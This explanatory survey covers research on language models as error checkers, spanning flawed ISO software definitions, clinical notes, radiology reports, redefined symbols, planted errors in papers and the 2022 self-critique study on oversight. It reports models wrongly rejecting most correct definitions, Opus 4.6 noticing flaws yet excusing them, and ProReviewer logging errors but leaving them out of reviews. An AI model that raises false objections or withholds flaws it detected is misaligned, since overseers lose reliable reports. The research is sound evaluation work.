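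### Definitions from a software standard

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested models on 4,618 definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary for systems and software engineering, and on one flawed version of each. The models did better on the flawed definitions than on the sound ones. The researchers had expected them to struggle with the flawed definitions and recognise the sound ones almost perfectly, because the standard was probably in the training data.

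Software introduced the flaws. It first tried to delete one qualifying phrase, preferably a prepositional phrase and otherwise a relative clause, adjective or appositive. It kept the subject, verb and main object, and rejected deletions that left a sentence incomplete. This worked for 2,678 definitions. For example, standby redundancy means keeping spare elements inoperative "until a failure occurs in a primary element". The software deleted "in a primary element", so the flawed version no longer specifies what has to fail.

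When no deletion worked, the software swapped words. It replaced nouns and some technical adjectives with related words chosen using GloVe, a method that turns words into lists of numbers so that related words get similar lists. Each replacement had a similarity to the original word of between 0.55 and 0.70, because words below that range were usually obvious mistakes and words above it were often synonyms. The software also exchanged fixed pairs such as "source" and "target". Swapping produced the other 1,940 flawed definitions. For example, the definition of an ontology changed from "logical structure of the terms used to describe a domain of knowledge" to "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects".

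Each model received one definition at a time, labeled it correct or incorrect, and gave a reason. The table shows the results for the six model settings.

| Model | Sound definitions accepted | Swaps detected | Deletions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 83.2% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 37.8% | 98.3% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 99.0% | 93.9% |
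| GPT-5 Nano, without reasoning | 32.9% | 96.0% | 87.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 22.2% | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 98.7% | 94.4% |

Opus 4.6 had the lowest detection rate. The other five had excellent detection rates, but they also rejected between 62% and 84% of the correct definitions. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had the highest overall detection rate and also rejected correct definitions most often.

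The next table separates skill from readiness to object. Its figures are calculated from the rates Ejaz and colleagues published and don't appear in their study. The study gives only one acceptance rate per model for definitions with swaps and those with deletions, so the calculations assume that rate applies to each type.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, swaps | Balanced accuracy, deletions | d-prime, swaps | d-prime, deletions |
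|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 79% | 62% | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 68% | 65% | 1.81 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 66% | 64% | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 Nano, without reasoning | 64% | 60% | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 59% | 56% | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 58% | 55% | 1.24 | 0.61 |

On swapped words, Opus 4.6 ranks last in detection but first in balanced accuracy and third in d-prime. The d-prime ranking is fragile because small differences in rates near 100% change d-prime a lot. GPT-5.2 with reasoning missed only about 19 swaps, and a few dozen more misses would have erased its d-prime lead over Opus. The strongest model therefore appears to do worst partly because models differ in how readily they object.

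Every model found deletions harder than swaps on both measures. Balanced accuracy on deletions also varied less between models, from 55% to 65%. If any part of this skill fails to improve with general capability, it is more likely to be noticing a missing qualifier than noticing a swapped word.

This adjustment also changes the comparison between the two GPT-5.2 settings. Ejaz and colleagues concluded that reasoning does not consistently help and may hurt, since detection was about 96% either way. But reasoning made the model a better, though still poor, checker. With reasoning, it accepted twice as many sound definitions, so its d-prime rose from 1.24 to 1.89 on swaps and from 0.61 to 1.11 on deletions.

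The test may be part of the problem. The researchers read 200 explanations per model. For most models, at least 86% of the sampled explanations for rejecting a sound definition relied on a misreading or an invented fault, but for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 62% contained accurate criticism that applied a stricter standard than the ISO vocabulary does. The published prompt also has a slot for the definition but none for the term it defines. If the models did not see the term, they had good reason to doubt many correct definitions.

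The swaps may also have been too easy. "A domain of aspects" sounds wrong even to someone who has never heard of an ontology, so a model could reject it for its awkward English. Ejaz and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: models learn to predict which words fit a context, which is almost exactly the skill needed to spot a swapped word.

The study doesn't show whether larger models are better at this, because it didn't test several sizes from one model family. The closest comparison is between GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2, both without reasoning. The smaller model was slightly better at separating flawed definitions from correct ones, but the two belong to different releases, and GPT-5 Nano's published counts cover only 4,355 of the 4,618 flawed definitions. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) tested models on the mistakes of people learning specialist English. It found that larger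 models were substantially better than smaller ones at finding wrong terms, such as "fat-liking" for "fat-soluble", but about equally good at correcting grammar.

### Repairing a definition without noticing

Ejaz and colleagues propose that a model with broad knowledge can fill in missing words and then approve the result. When GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted the shortened definition of standby redundancy, its explanation correctly added that the spare takes over when the primary element fails, a detail missing from the definition. Demand paging is a technique for moving pages of data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when a program needs them. Opus 4.6 accepted a definition that left out "to main storage" and put the destination back in its explanation. Naik and colleagues saw a similar failure in proofs, where a model supplied a missing argument and then approved the proof.

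If this happens often, checkers could get worse at noticing gaps as they learn more, because they would have more knowledge to fill them with. The evidence for this is thin. The researchers found 78 flawed definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one other model rejected. But the other models also rejected most sound definitions, so their rejections don't show that they noticed the gaps. GPT-5.2 also detected almost as many deletions with reasoning as without it.

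Opus 4.6 also seems to have detected many flaws but dismissed them as unimportant. In 62% of the sampled cases where it accepted a flawed definition, its explanation discussed the flaw but excused it. If Opus had rejected every definition whose flaw it excused, its overall detection rate would have risen from 63% to roughly 86%.

Accepting a flawed definition was sometimes reasonable. All six settings accepted the same 69 flawed definitions, and 62 of these had lost a phrase. One was the definition of "conversational", which describes a system whose interaction with its user resembles human dialogue. The software had removed "between the user and the system", but most readers would assume it. The two reasoning models also tended to accept the same flawed definitions. Opus accepted 147 (81%) of the 182 that GPT-5.2 accepted, compared with 37% of flawed definitions overall. Both models may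 miss the same kinds of error, or some of the deletions may have done little harm. A panel of software engineers could help distinguish between these explanations by judging which deletions make a definition wrong.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical work, and also found that judges had more trouble with missing content than with most wrong words. Judges distinguished flawed records from sound ones well when the fault was a wrong patient identifier, dose, unit or code, with paired discrimination scores of 0.83 to 0.93. Scores fell to between 0.45 and 0.74 for missing steps and misused evidence. However, the lowest score was for misreported clinical values, which are wrong content rather than missing content. Some judges apparently recognised an error but did not treat it as a reason to flag the record.

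### Clinical notes in matched pairs

Finding errors in clinical notes usually takes medical knowledge. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) includes an example in which a note reports that an enzyme is overactive and concludes that the patient has homocystinuria. The correct diagnosis is gout, but a reader could not spot the mistake from the wording alone.

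In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each note with an error had a correct version that differed by one sentence. The models judged each note separately, and the researchers counted how often a model was right about both notes in a pair. Random guessing would be right about both 25% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models scored lower.

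That description is too harsh, because a coin flip would also be wrong about both notes 25% of the time, by flagging the sound note and passing the flawed one. The study's published rates allow a rough estimate of how often the models did this:

both right − both wrong = detection rate + acceptance rate − 1

The formula works because pairs in which the model flags both notes add equally to the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so they cancel out. The estimates in the last column of the table use this formula and are approximate, mainly because the Japanese pairs reuse some of the sound notes.

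| Model | Detection rate | Acceptance rate | Both right | Both wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 3% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85.2% | 21.0% | 10.2% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 84.1% | 17.5% | 10.2% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.9% | 34.5% | 14.6% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 63.6% | 51.4% | 20.0% | 5% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 83.5% | 27.8% | 17.0% | 6% |
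| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 56.4% | 49.4% | 12.1% | 6% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% | 7% |

These models mostly gave both notes the same verdict. When the verdicts differed, they usually favored the correct note. By this estimate, the share of such pairs that the model got right rose from 54% in the smallest Llama model to 61% and then 80% in the larger ones. In Gemma it rose from 59% to 72%. In Qwen it fell from 75% to 66%, then rose to 80%.

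The larger Llama and Gemma models raised fewer false alarms and separated the notes better than the smaller ones, although their detection rates alone would suggest inverse scaling. Their skill was still low. Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. The gains with size also depended on the language. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, the share of pairs with both verdicts right rose by 18.7 points on one English test set but fell by 1.0 point on its Chinese counterpart.

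Zhang and Beheshti also looked at which sentence each model cited as evidence. In the main English test set, among pairs where a model had flagged both notes, it had cited the sentence containing the real error in the flawed note in 70% of pairs on average. In 38%, it had also cited the matching sentence in the sound note. The models seemed to pick out the sentence that mattered, often the diagnosis, without detecting whether it was right. This is less impressive than finding an error, since a diagnosis is an obvious place to look.

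Prompting models to prefer "no error" when in doubt did not solve the problem. Seven of the 15 models went from flagging most notes to passing most on at least one test set. Medical training often helped more than size. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters got both notes right in 10.2% of pairs, while MedGemma, a medical version of the same size, did so in 23.1%. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model in the study, scored 42.3% on the main English set, compared with 24.3% for the best open model.

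Myles and colleagues tested more model sizes on MEDEC, the collection from which that English set comes. With the standard prompt, Qwen3 models improved from 51.3% accuracy at 0.6 billion parameters to 60.6% at 14 billion, then dropped to 57.8% at 32 billion. Newer releases did no better than older ones. GPT-5 scored 66.9%, against 67.5% for o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.8%, against 70.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two doctors scored 79.6% and 71.6%.

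Most of this apparent flat scaling across generations disappeared when the researchers improved the prompts with an automatic method, in which a second model reads the checker's mistakes and rewrites its instructions. GPT-5 rose to 78.5%, close to the better doctor's score. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose to 69.0%, just ahead of the 14-billion one at 68.3%, while the two smallest models stayed close to 50%. The larger models had skill that the standard prompt did not bring out, which the smallest ones apparently lacked.

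### Errors that contradict the rest of the document

Checkers do much better when the document contains the information that exposes the error. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) altered the conclusions of cancer scan reports but left the detailed findings unchanged. Some changes swapped left for right, one body site for another, or mild for severe. Others replaced the whole conclusion. A checker could find every error by comparing the two parts of the report.

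Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters detected 84.6% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 14.2%, and its balanced accuracy was 84%. The 70-billion-parameter model in the clinical-note study reached only about 58%. Comparing two passages is probably easier than checking a note against medical knowledge recalled from memory, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

Warr and colleagues also trained small models on hospital reports and then on examples of the planted errors. A model with 15 million parameters reached 94.4%, and one with 94 million scored 0.2 points higher. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model also reached 94.4% after training on the same task. For a narrow, well-defined set of errors, training on those errors can matter far more than model size.

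However, a trained checker may learn to detect planted errors instead of the ones people make. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) tested a checker on translated manuals for farm machinery. Before training, it flagged 19% of the passages with planted errors and 19% of all passages, which is no better than chance. After training, it detected 93% to 98% of the wrong words, even though different models had planted the errors for training and for testing. But on real Finnish translations, its alerts were less reliable than these detection rates suggested.

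### Familiar meanings and stated ones

The belief that bigger models handle changed meanings worse comes partly from an experiment with Python. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested models on programs that began by swapping the names of two built-in functions, such as "len", which measures length, and "print", which displays text. After the swap, correct code had to use each name for the other function. For 1,000 real functions, the researchers compared the probability each model assigned to the correct version with the probability it assigned to the ordinary version, which was now wrong.

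Every model preferred the wrong version. This preference grew stronger with size in the GPT-3 and OPT families but stayed mostly flat in the CodeGen models, which specialise in code. When the team showed chat models both versions and asked them to pick the correct one, the Claude models of the time did so in 10% to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in fewer than 4%. Because each choice was between two versions, these results reflect habit and can't be explained by a general readiness to object.

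The Inverse Scaling Prize included a similar task in ordinary language. One item redefines π as 462, and the model must give its first digit. McKenzie and colleagues found that the smallest model in every series scored above chance, but in more than half of the series the largest model scored at or below chance. That trend has since reversed. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave newer models 1,244 redefinition items from the prize. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%.

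Even a model that follows redefined symbols in short programs can revert to their usual meanings in long ones. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models formal rules for a small programming language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction. On short programs written by people, GPT-4o mini got 6% right under the swapped rules, GPT-5 mini 79% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% or 98%, depending on how the researchers wrote the rules. On machine-generated programs of around 800 lines, Gemini scored 69% with ordinary symbols and 26% or 39% with swapped ones.

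Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) ran a related test that is closer to checking, described in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. They paired valid programs with versions containing an error such as division by zero, and asked open models for a verdict on which programs would run. The models did especially poorly when symbols had changed meaning, which required them to keep applying an unfamiliar rule even to give a one-word answer. Their accuracy fell further as programs became more complex.

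*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six models on 50 reworded programming problems. One series of edits replaced "characters" with increasingly obscure terms such as "graphemes" and "phonemes". Another reversed key words, for example by changing "max" to "min". The researchers ran each solution on the tests for the original problem, so a pass suggested that the model had ignored the change. With the original function name in place, 56% of the programs still passed after the obscure substitutions and 46% after the reversals. Models with reasoning ignored the obscure terms slightly more often than those without it.

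The study is weaker evidence about checking than its title suggests. Ismailov and Asanova did not ask the models whether the wording was right, and a sensible programmer might treat "non-space phonemes" in a question about text as a slip for "characters". They also did not write new tests, so passing the original ones doesn't prove that a program is wrong for the new problem, and failing them doesn't prove that the model understood the change. Still, hiding the function's descriptive name made models less likely to return the old solution, which suggests that they had relied on recognising a familiar problem.

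### When the definition is somewhere else

All of these redefinition tests give the model the new meaning, but contracts and manuals often define a term once, many pages from where they use it. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only this clause will probably conclude that the distributor must report unauthorised use of a similar name that is not in the exhibit, because the clause doesn't include the narrower definition.

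The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions about an invented vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, the models made these errors:

| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common words with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented words | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Words with their usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

GPT-6 Astra made far fewer errors than DeepSeek on ordinary words, but only about a sixth fewer on redefined common words. More capability can't supply a definition that exists only in a document the model has not seen. Unlike an invented word, a redefined common word also gives the reader no sign that it needs to be looked up.

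Ordinary self-checking methods did little to reveal the problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of the 761 questions wrong on its first attempt. When the researchers asked it each of those questions ten more times, it repeated the same wrong answer every time on 93, and a majority vote was still wrong on 142. On redefined common words, neither the model's stated confidence nor disagreement among its answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

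Giving DeepSeek the source definition raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%, while having it write its own explanation from general knowledge raised it only to 71%. On real contracts, which were harder, giving GPT-5.6 Terra the contract's definition fixed 163 of its 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers may come from faulty questions, because models wrote most of the answer keys. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, most of them chosen because they were already in doubt, and found clear support for only 10 of the keys. In other cases the definition may not have been enough, since it can refer to other parts of the document. One question depended on an exhibit that had been redacted from the contract.

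## Finding errors planted in scientific papers

Reviewing a scientific paper requires following the mathematics, knowing what the cited papers found, and noticing when the abstract contradicts a table ten pages later. Nobody has a complete list of the errors in an ordinary paper, so researchers usually test reviewers by planting errors. They alter a few passages in a real paper, ask for a review, and count how many of the alterations the reviewer points out. In some studies, they also request a review of the original to check for false alarms.

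*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an earlier experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. An AI reviewer could therefore miss many such flaws and still be useful.

### Making errors worth finding

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) began with 623 papers from ICML, another large machine-learning conference. An AI model listed each paper's main claims and, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages so that the paper no longer supported it. A fresh copy of the same model discarded errors that looked too easy, then searched the altered papers for the rest. The researchers threw out every error it found. This left 7% of the errors written by GPT-5 and 39% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final test had 713 flawed papers with one error each. Human annotators checked 58 of the errors and rejected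 one.

This filtering makes the scores a poor guide to how many errors a model would find in practice. The test consists of errors that a leading model had failed to find, so low scores were likely. GPT-5 scored highest, at 39%.

Xi and colleagues also limited each model to ten short excerpts, with the most serious first, because a model that quoted the whole paper would always include the error. Longer lists still helped. GPT-5 typically returned nine excerpts and Gemini 2.5 Pro four, and GPT-5 found about twice as many errors (39% against 20%). Most of that advantage came from excerpts after the third, since the gap shrinks to 19% against 16% if only the first three count.

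Some planted errors don't deserve a reviewer's comment. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), two people inspected some of the planted errors and agreed that 22 were valid errors that a review should catch and nine were too minor to mention. A reviewer with good judgment would lose marks for ignoring those nine.

### Successive releases on the same hundred errors

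Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 kinds of error that ranged from statistical mistakes to unsupported causal claims. Models caught the errors in the first version so easily that the test didn't show which were better. Litvak then made it harder, partly by deleting important text instead of inserting mistakes, so the scores below depend on the difficulty Litvak chose. They come from runs between March and June 2026, and an AI judge decided which comments matched a planted error. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial reviewing services.

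| System | Comments made | Errors caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 704 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 512 | 71 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 421 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 356 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 310 | 59 |
| Refine.ink | 305 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 278 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 227 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 203 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 200 | 36 |
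| Reviewer3 | 125 | 30 |

The table lists the systems by number of comments, which is also their order by errors caught, except for the two GPT-5.5 settings.

Between releases, OpenAI's models caught more errors and Anthropic's caught fewer, but the number of comments changed in the same direction. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 caught six more errors than GPT-5.4 and made 67% more comments. With reasoning, it caught 15 more errors and made 84% more comments. Opus 4.8 caught seven fewer errors than Opus 4.6 and made 27% fewer comments. Turning reasoning on for GPT-5.4 also reduced both counts, by four errors and a third of its comments. Opus 4.8 may have become more selective about what to report without becoming worse at noticing errors. The two Opus results may also come from different settings, since Litvak labels only the newer one as using extended thinking.

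A review may be long because the reviewer found more real flaws, and the original papers presumably had some besides the planted errors. But Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right, so these results don't show how much of GPT-5.5's gain came from skill and how much from objecting more. The best sign of skill is that GPT-5.5 caught five more errors with reasoning than without it, while making 192 fewer comments. This is weak evidence, because a difference of five errors out of 100 could be chance. The 15-point rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is less likely to be chance.

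### Errors that better models find more often

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found larger differences between models in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics, and gave six models the same single prompt. Detection rates ranged from 14.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a cheap model, to 59.8% for GPT-5.5. They also ran the models inside OpenAIReview, a program that has the model read a paper one passage at a time and keep a running summary of its definitions and claims. This raised the range to 33.0% to 71.6%. GPT-5.5 with the single prompt still beat all four cheaper models inside the program, so the choice of model mattered more than the software around it.

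GPT-5.5 inside the program caught 85% of flaws in experimental design or analysis, 83% of false claims and 70% of faulty arguments. With the single prompt, it caught between 60% and 67% of each type. The program probably did better partly because it produced about 19 comments per paper, compared with about four from the single prompt.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false alarms on the altered papers, but another of their tests gives a rough idea of how well the models tell weaker papers from better ones. They paired machine-learning papers so that one was much better received than the other, judging by citations, acceptance decisions and reviewers' scores, and checked which drew more comments. Commenting more on every paper would not improve a model's result. GPT-5.5 commented more on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 74%. Of the four cheaper models, three did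 so in 60% to 62% of pairs, while Grok 4.1 Fast reached 80% with about five comments per paper. Reception is a noisy measure of quality, but the two strongest models do seem to be responding to differences in quality and not just writing longer reviews.

Detection also depends on how close an error is to a paper's main claims. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers. A model mapped each paper's claims, evidence and methods as a network, and the researchers measured distance by counting the links between each altered statement and the nearest main claim. Their own reviewing system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, counting an error as caught if any of four reviews mentioned it. The detection rate fell as distance increased for every system they tested, including their own.

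Teo and colleagues also replaced the GPT model in an older reviewing system with Claude Sonnet 4. Detection rose considerably, most of all for main claims. The new version also read papers in full, whereas the old one had truncated them, so the change of model may not explain all of the improvement.

These studies show that newer and more expensive models tend to find more planted errors. This is weaker evidence about scale than a comparison of different sizes from one model family, which none of the studies makes on planted errors.

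### What prompts and tools add

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured wrong objections as well as detection. The researchers planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the models' training data ended. The errors were of four types: misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics, and general issues such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a figure in the abstract, while one blatant error made two percentages that should total 100 add up to 115.

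Every system also reviewed a clean copy of each paper. The researchers assessed the systems' objections to these copies using AI judges, Python code and algebra software. They define the false-positive rate as the share of these objections that were clearly wrong. This differs from the false-alarm rate, so it can't be combined with the detection rate to calculate d-prime.

The table shows the results for astrophysics. The short prompt is a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the long one gives almost 6,000 words of instructions.

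| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | Objections judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% | 7% |
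| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Code, long | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% | 4% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 3% |

With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the gap was widest in mathematics and numbers. The long prompt tripled Gemini's detection rate but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's. On the machine-learning papers, however, the long prompt helped all three models, by 17 points for GPT-5.5, 28 for Claude and 40 for Gemini. Gemini apparently had skill that it did not use when prompted for an ordinary review.

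Naming the kinds of error to look for produced most of this gain. With a 471-word prompt that did little else, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the astrophysics errors, more than it found with the long prompt. But 17% of its objections to the clean papers were wrong, compared with 3% with the long prompt.

Objections about mathematics were wrong most often. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. A high detection rate for mathematical errors therefore comes with many false alarms. These percentages are less certain than the detection rates because the AI judges often disagreed about the clean papers, and no person checked their verdicts on those papers. For detection, a human annotator checked one paper and agreed with the AI judges in 127 of 132 cases.

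Tools helped when the system used them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run programs and download papers, and in this test it used Opus 4.7. With the long prompt, it wrote scripts to check the arithmetic and caught 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 79% for Opus 4.7 without tools. With the short prompt, it wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than the model without tools.

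Tools mattered most for catching citation errors. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, has to download and read cited papers. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. Skepthical had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, where it caught 53% of citation errors and GPT-5.5 caught 58% with the long prompt and no access to the cited papers. The models seem to know the machine-learning literature better, and a specialist could spot more of the citation errors there from memory, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern with recalled facts, which models recognised well only when many people had written about them.

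Prompting can also help weaker models detect more errors, though they may still miss most of them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, on 145 errors in 55 conference submissions. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures. Alharbi did not measure false alarms, so the models may have caught some of the extra errors because they were readier to object. When given the figures, the models detected fewer errors and scored the papers higher.

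With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. This weakness is unlikely to last. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, the capable systems caught 69% of the blatant general errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and those errors included abstracts that contradicted their papers.

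Training can matter as much as prompting. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to keep a log of open questions and claims to verify as it reads, and to use the log to decide which section to read next. On 115 papers with one planted logical error each, the model found 27% of the errors. The best of three other reviewing systems, all built on a 397-billion-parameter model, found 21%.

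The small model's lead amounts to about seven papers, and the large model followed a different reviewing procedure, so the result doesn't establish that the small model was the better checker. The large model also wrote the example reviews used in the first stage of the small model's training. The result does show that a good procedure and suitable training can help a small model find errors. Training on human reviews alone helps much less. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, a model of similar size trained on about 79,000 human reviews found fewer than 2% of the errors.

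ProReviewer noticed some errors while reading and recorded them in its log, but left them out of its final review. A count of errors in reviews therefore depends on both which errors a model detects and which of those it reports. Opus 4.6 similarly discussed flaws in software definitions but then excused them.

### What still gets missed

Different models together find more errors than any one of them, because the errors they miss only partly overlap. In the psychology papers, the general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the two commercial services brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times turned up no new errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, six models together caught 83.3% of the planted errors, nearly 12 percentage points more than the best single model.

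Pooling also combines the systems' false alarms. The 11 entries in the psychology table together made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, counting duplicates. A few systems would have given most of the gain, but a person would still have had to sort the real errors from hundreds of other comments.

All seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's test were omissions, so there was no incorrect text to flag. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of its preregistration (a public record of the planned analysis) and a statement that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. No system pointed out that they were missing. Some of these misses may be forgivable, since a reviewer might not expect every paper to include such a statement. The systems did catch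 some omissions, but Litvak does not give a separate detection rate for them. Omissions are still the strongest candidate in these studies for a type of error that persists despite using better models and more of them.

Citation errors, in which a paper misdescribes its sources, also remain hard to catch. Zubeldia and colleagues found that the capable systems caught, on average, 9% of subtle citation errors in astrophysics and 22% in machine learning, and only 24% and 52% of blatant ones. Among the general issues, systems caught typos more often than the middle grade of error, which included methods that did not match the results and appeals to evidence missing from the paper.

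Models also seem to miss many small changes to formulas, but the evidence conflicts. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 caught only 46% of them with a single prompt and 47% inside OpenAIReview. But they ran all their models without reasoning, and when they manually checked 40 planted errors of all types, they could confirm only 33 as valid. The doubtful ones included many small numerical edits. GPT-5.5 caught between 74% and 91% of the mathematical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, depending on the field and the prompt.

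Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Teo and colleagues gave their system papers that had been withdrawn by their authors, and compared its reviews with the stated reasons for withdrawal. It raised a similar problem in 26% of cases and exactly the same one in 16%, far below the rate at which it found contradictions planted in main claims. The other systems they tested did worse. The two tests differ in other ways, since most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics and some of the stated reasons were too vague to match with confidence. But planted errors can also be easier to spot because of how they read. Human raters thought that about a third of a sample of the contradictions did not fit smoothly with the sentences around them.

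Nobody knows how common each type of error is in published work. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly across categories and warns that the kinds AI reviewers miss could be the most common and important in real papers.

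## Saying what is wrong, and convincing the person who must decide

A checker can suspect that a piece of work is wrong without being able to say why. That may be enough to reject the work, but nobody can confirm or correct the error until the checker states what it is and where it is. Leike's hope that a second model could point out bugs to a person depends on the model being able to do this, and on the person believing sound critiques and dismissing unsound ones.

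### Knowing and saying in 2022

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) measured how far models' critiques lagged behind the models' own judgment. They trained five models of increasing capability to summarise one aspect of a passage, to judge whether a summary had any flaw, and to write critiques. Each model learned all the tasks together, so any information it had about a mistake when summarising should also have been available when it wrote critiques. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

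The researchers put three skills on one scale, the quality of the summaries that result:

- Generator (G): the average quality of a single summary.
- Discriminator (D): the quality when the model writes two summaries and keeps the one it judges less likely to have a flaw.
- Critique (C): the quality when the model writes two summaries and a critique of each, and a person's rating of how valid and severe the critiques are decides which summary to keep.

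The gaps are the differences between these scores:

GD = D − G, GC = C − G, CD = D − C

Suppose half of a model's summaries are flawless. A perfect judge choosing between two of them would get a flawless one 75% of the time. If choosing by the model's own judgment achieves 65% and choosing by its critiques achieves 60%, the GD gap is 15 points, the GC gap is 10 and the CD gap is 5. A positive CD gap means that the model's own judgment is a better guide to which summary is flawless than the critiques it can give to a person.

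On summaries, the CD gap stayed positive and showed no trend with scale, though the gains from judgment and from critiques may both have grown slightly. Four artificial tasks, on which software could check both answers and critiques, gave mixed results. The gap was positive on a logic puzzle but negative on addition and on reading comprehension questions. It may have shrunk with model size on most of these tasks, but on reading comprehension it moved in the opposite direction.

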